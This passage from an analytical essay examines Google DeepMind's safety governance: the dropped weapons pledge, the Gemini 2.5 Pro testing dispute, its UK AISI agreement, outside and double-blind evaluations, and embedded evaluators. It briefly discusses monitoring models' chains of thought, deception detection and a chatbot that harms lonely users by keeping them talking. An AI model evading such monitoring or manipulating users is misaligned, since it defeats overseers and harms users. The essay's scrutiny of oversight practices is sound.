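The military pledge did not last either. In 2018, after protests over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI Principles in February 2025. Two months later, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he said. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that companies needed to work with governments. He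 also pointed out that anyone could already use open models for any purpose, and said the lab would concentrate on specialised work it was unusually good at, such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

These are serious reasons to change a policy, but his claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" is hard to accept. His reason was that Google would still weigh benefits against harms and respect international law. But the old text ruled some uses out, whereas a promise to weigh benefits against harms leaves Google free to decide each case.

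In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, and staff in London began trying to form a union. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 research plan, resigned in June after months of trying to change the company's course from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes powerful people and institutions failing "one after another" to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Some of his account relies on private conversations he does not publish, and he warns readers to allow for that.

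Google may keep its promises about safety research even though it dropped one about military contracts, which are a separate matter. Still, employees' protests did not stop the Pentagon deal, and a safety researcher who disagreed with a launch might have no more power than Turner did.

### Publishing and outside ratings

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month delay and needed approval from more people. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. It had also blocked one about weaknesses in ChatGPT, for fear of looking hostile to OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed research on security flaws and said it published such work after giving the affected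 companies time to fix them.

A delay can be sensible when a paper explains how to break into a model that millions of people use. If the employee's account is right, the blocked comparison with rivals is more worrying, because customers and governments would want to know about it. A company can also avoid finding a result by not starting the study, and no publication policy would reveal that.

Google DeepMind's researchers can still criticise the industry in public. In September 2026, Shah and Dragan wrote in an essay for the DeepMind Institute that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued a worrying decline in how well people can follow a model's reasoning. According to 凤凰网, they warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this, and that regulation could help. Their example was a competitor's model, but the warning also applies to Google.

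Independent ratings give Google DeepMind middling marks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very powerful AI. It gave Google DeepMind a C-minus in July 2025 and a C that December, behind Anthropic and OpenAI both times. The company said in response to the July grade that its safety work went well beyond what the ratings captured. That is plausible, because the graders rely mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, but Google DeepMind could give them more to assess by publishing more.

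## What does Google DeepMind share with outside researchers and governments?

Google DeepMind lets several outside organisations test its models, does research with some of them, and releases tools that anyone can use. It sets most of the terms, and it decides for itself whether an outsider's findings justify holding back a model.

### Testing by the UK government

Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI "to test our most capable models" since the institute opened in November 2023. The institute is publicly funded and has roughly 100 staff, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Google and other labs take part voluntarily.

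The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and it shares the results with the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," one of its computer scientists told the newspaper. This probably makes the models safer, but the public cannot easily tell whether a company has closed a particular gap.

UK AISI also publishes some of its own findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, including their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. The report is useful for seeing how fast the whole field is moving, but less useful for deciding whether to trust the latest Gemini.

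According to a UK government factsheet, the institute tests leading systems both before and after release. It could not test Gemini 2.5 Pro until after the model was released.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Fortune (2025) reports that the companies that signed promised to be open about how they carried out safety evaluations, unless this increased risk or gave away too much commercially sensitive information. They also promised to share further details with the government of their home country, which for Google is the United States, and to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics helped to assess the risks.

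Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. When Fortune asked whether British or American government evaluators had received the model, Google did not answer directly, but said it had done its own tests before release. On 16 April it published a short report, called a model card, that did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers".

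Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the delay and the missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before releasing the model. He said a more charitable explanation was that Google had finished the testing but now held back results until a model was available to all its users.

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it confirmed to TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release.

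The parliamentarians had a strong case on openness, because Google had promised to explain the role of outsiders and then said nothing about them for a month, even when reporters asked. The parliamentarians' complaint about UK AISI's late access was weaker, because Google had not promised a foreign government a test before every release. Still, late testing loses much of its value, since people can misuse a model from the day it is released. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the same reason. According to PauseAI, the "preview" version that Google documented in April was essentially the same model as the experimental one.

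### The agreement of December 2025

Four months after the letter, Google DeepMind and the British government signed a broader agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Hassabis signed for the company and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, for the government. The agreement lasts 36 months, is voluntary and "not legally binding", and commits neither side to spend anything. The formal party is Google LLC, so the agreement did not lapse when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive.

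The company promises UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and joint research on safety and security. The two sides will also exchange information about signs that AI progress is speeding up, its economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum does not define "priority" or mention model weights or access before release, and it gives the institute no power to delay a launch. A repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode would therefore not clearly break it.

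In their post, Isaac and Larter describe a more generous arrangement, in which the company shares "our proprietary models, data and ideas" and publishes findings jointly with UK AISI. Access to training data would remove one of the main obstacles for outside researchers, but Isaac and Larter do not say which data the company will share.

The joint research covers three areas. The first is monitoring models' chains of thought. The second is what the company calls "socioaffective misalignment", when a model follows its instructions correctly but harms the person using it. For example, a companion chatbot might keep a lonely user talking for hours every night. The third is AI's economic effects. Researchers will simulate real-world tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity to help predict how AI will affect jobs.

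Of the three subjects, only monitoring directly concerns keeping control of a dangerous model. The other two are worth studying, but they are easier for a company to share because researchers can learn a lot about them without seeing how Gemini works.

Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reported that no money would change hands and that both sides would contribute people and research resources. He asked William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, whether UK AISI could stay objective about the company's models now that the two were research partners. Isaac did not answer directly. He said that the research was "a separate kind of relationship", focused on future questions instead of present models, and that anyone would be able to review the published results.

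Kahn's question goes beyond the research partnership, because the British government wants other things from Google. In the same memorandum, the two sides agree to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for Whitehall departments. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*, also promise British scientists priority access to the company's scientific AI tools and an automated materials laboratory in the UK. A minister who values these offers may not welcome a harsh report on Gemini. However, the memorandum rules out any advantage for Google in public procurement. Five months after the signing, The Star reported that UK AISI had found major gaps in Gemini, so the partnership had not kept that criticism out of the newspapers.

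### Private testers

Google also uses private testers. Isaac and Larter name three that worked on Gemini 3: Vaultis, Dreadnode and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google picks the groups for their expertise, and they choose their own methods. Google then compares their findings with its own and takes them into account when deciding whether the model has reached one of Google's critical capability levels. The report's description of the testing doesn't mention payment or any right for the testers to publish.

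For chemical and biological weapons, outside testers role-played attack scenarios with Gemini 3 Pro. They found that it might save time for people with technical training, but gave untrained people little help and sometimes set them back. For radiological and nuclear weapons, testers rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, because its answers were not complete or practical enough to help an attacker much. Google refers to all these testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot ask them whether they agree with its summary. The AI Agent Index, a university catalogue of AI agents and their safety practices, found the same problem with the Gemini app, whose outside testers Google mentioned but did not name.

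Google reports that the outside results on these weapons were consistent with its own. That is reassuring only if the testers had a fair chance of finding something Google had missed. They tested an earlier version of the model, which Google judged to be about as capable as the final one. Google has given testers fairly useful access in the past. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, outside groups had several weeks with the model, but no access to its weights. They could turn its safety filters down or off, which let them see what an attacker might get from the model after defeating the filters.

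The company's reports have grown longer since the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) introduced its approach to safety for a new flagship model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

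Fifteen days after that post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. When models are released this quickly, outside testers need access to every important one, and Google has not committed to providing it. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind commits to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate".

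### Tests that neither side can see

Outside testing also has a security problem. Either Google could see the testers' questions, which might make them less useful for testing later models, or the testers must hold a copy of the model's weights. Contracts and promises not to keep records help protect the questions, but testers have to trust Google to honour them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a way round this. The model answers the testers' questions inside a sealed computing environment on Google Cloud. The testers cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions, and both sides can confirm this with cryptographic checks. Google tried it with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations: OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

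The method would suit the secret tests that Hassabis wants his Standards Body to write. It also partly addresses the concern that outside researchers might steal a model, since they never hold a copy. But the pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, so it did not show that the company would use the method with its most powerful model.

### What the whole field can use

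Google DeepMind is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up in 2023. That October, the Forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, especially on evaluating models. The fund lets academics do safety research without joining a company, though $10 million is far too little to build anything like the AI Safety Project.

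The Forum also helped pay for an experiment by Panoplia Laboratories, which gave some novices access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others only the internet, then compared how well the two groups did laboratory work relevant to a biological attack. Written tests cannot settle whether AI helps novices do such work, because much of the difficulty lies in skills that people learn by hand. Google used the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which may be the finished version of the same trial. Among 153 novices, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models they used are now well behind the frontier, so researchers will have to keep repeating such trials.

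Google DeepMind's researchers also write papers with competitors. In July 2025, some of them joined colleagues from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations to write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that new training methods could make chains of thought harder to monitor and urged companies to guard against this. A shared position makes it easier for researchers at one company to object when another stops following it, as Shah and Dragan did a year later over GPT-6 Astra.

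Some of the most useful help Google DeepMind gives outside researchers requires no agreement with the company. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 interpretability tools for Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. Each tool is a small neural network that breaks down the activity at one point in the model into simpler patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. A student can find a pattern linked to flattery, for example, strengthen it, and see whether the model flatters more. Training these tools takes a lot of computing power, which few university groups could afford. A second version, for the newer Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025. Google does not control what people publish using these tools. But Gemma models are much smaller than Gemini, so some findings may not apply to Gemini.

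### Evaluators inside the company

Two of Google DeepMind's rivals gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

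An evaluator who works inside Google DeepMind can study the company as well as the model. Someone testing Gemini from outside learns how it answers, but has little chance of learning that a team dropped an awkward experiment or that managers overruled a warning. An employee told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked an unflattering paper. An embedded evaluator might notice that kind of decision, which an outside tester would miss.

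The terms that Google DeepMind has published for UK AISI and its private testers do not go this far. Google DeepMind has promised UK AISI the broadest access, but joint papers on future questions do not replace an independent report on how the company handles its current models. The double-blind method protects testers' questions but keeps the testers outside the company. Apollo Research has tested Gemini from outside and now assesses OpenAI from within, so it may soon be able to judge how much the difference matters.

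Google has agreed under the White House Accord to hire auditors by 31 December. They could narrow the gap if Google lets them question its staff and publish what they find.
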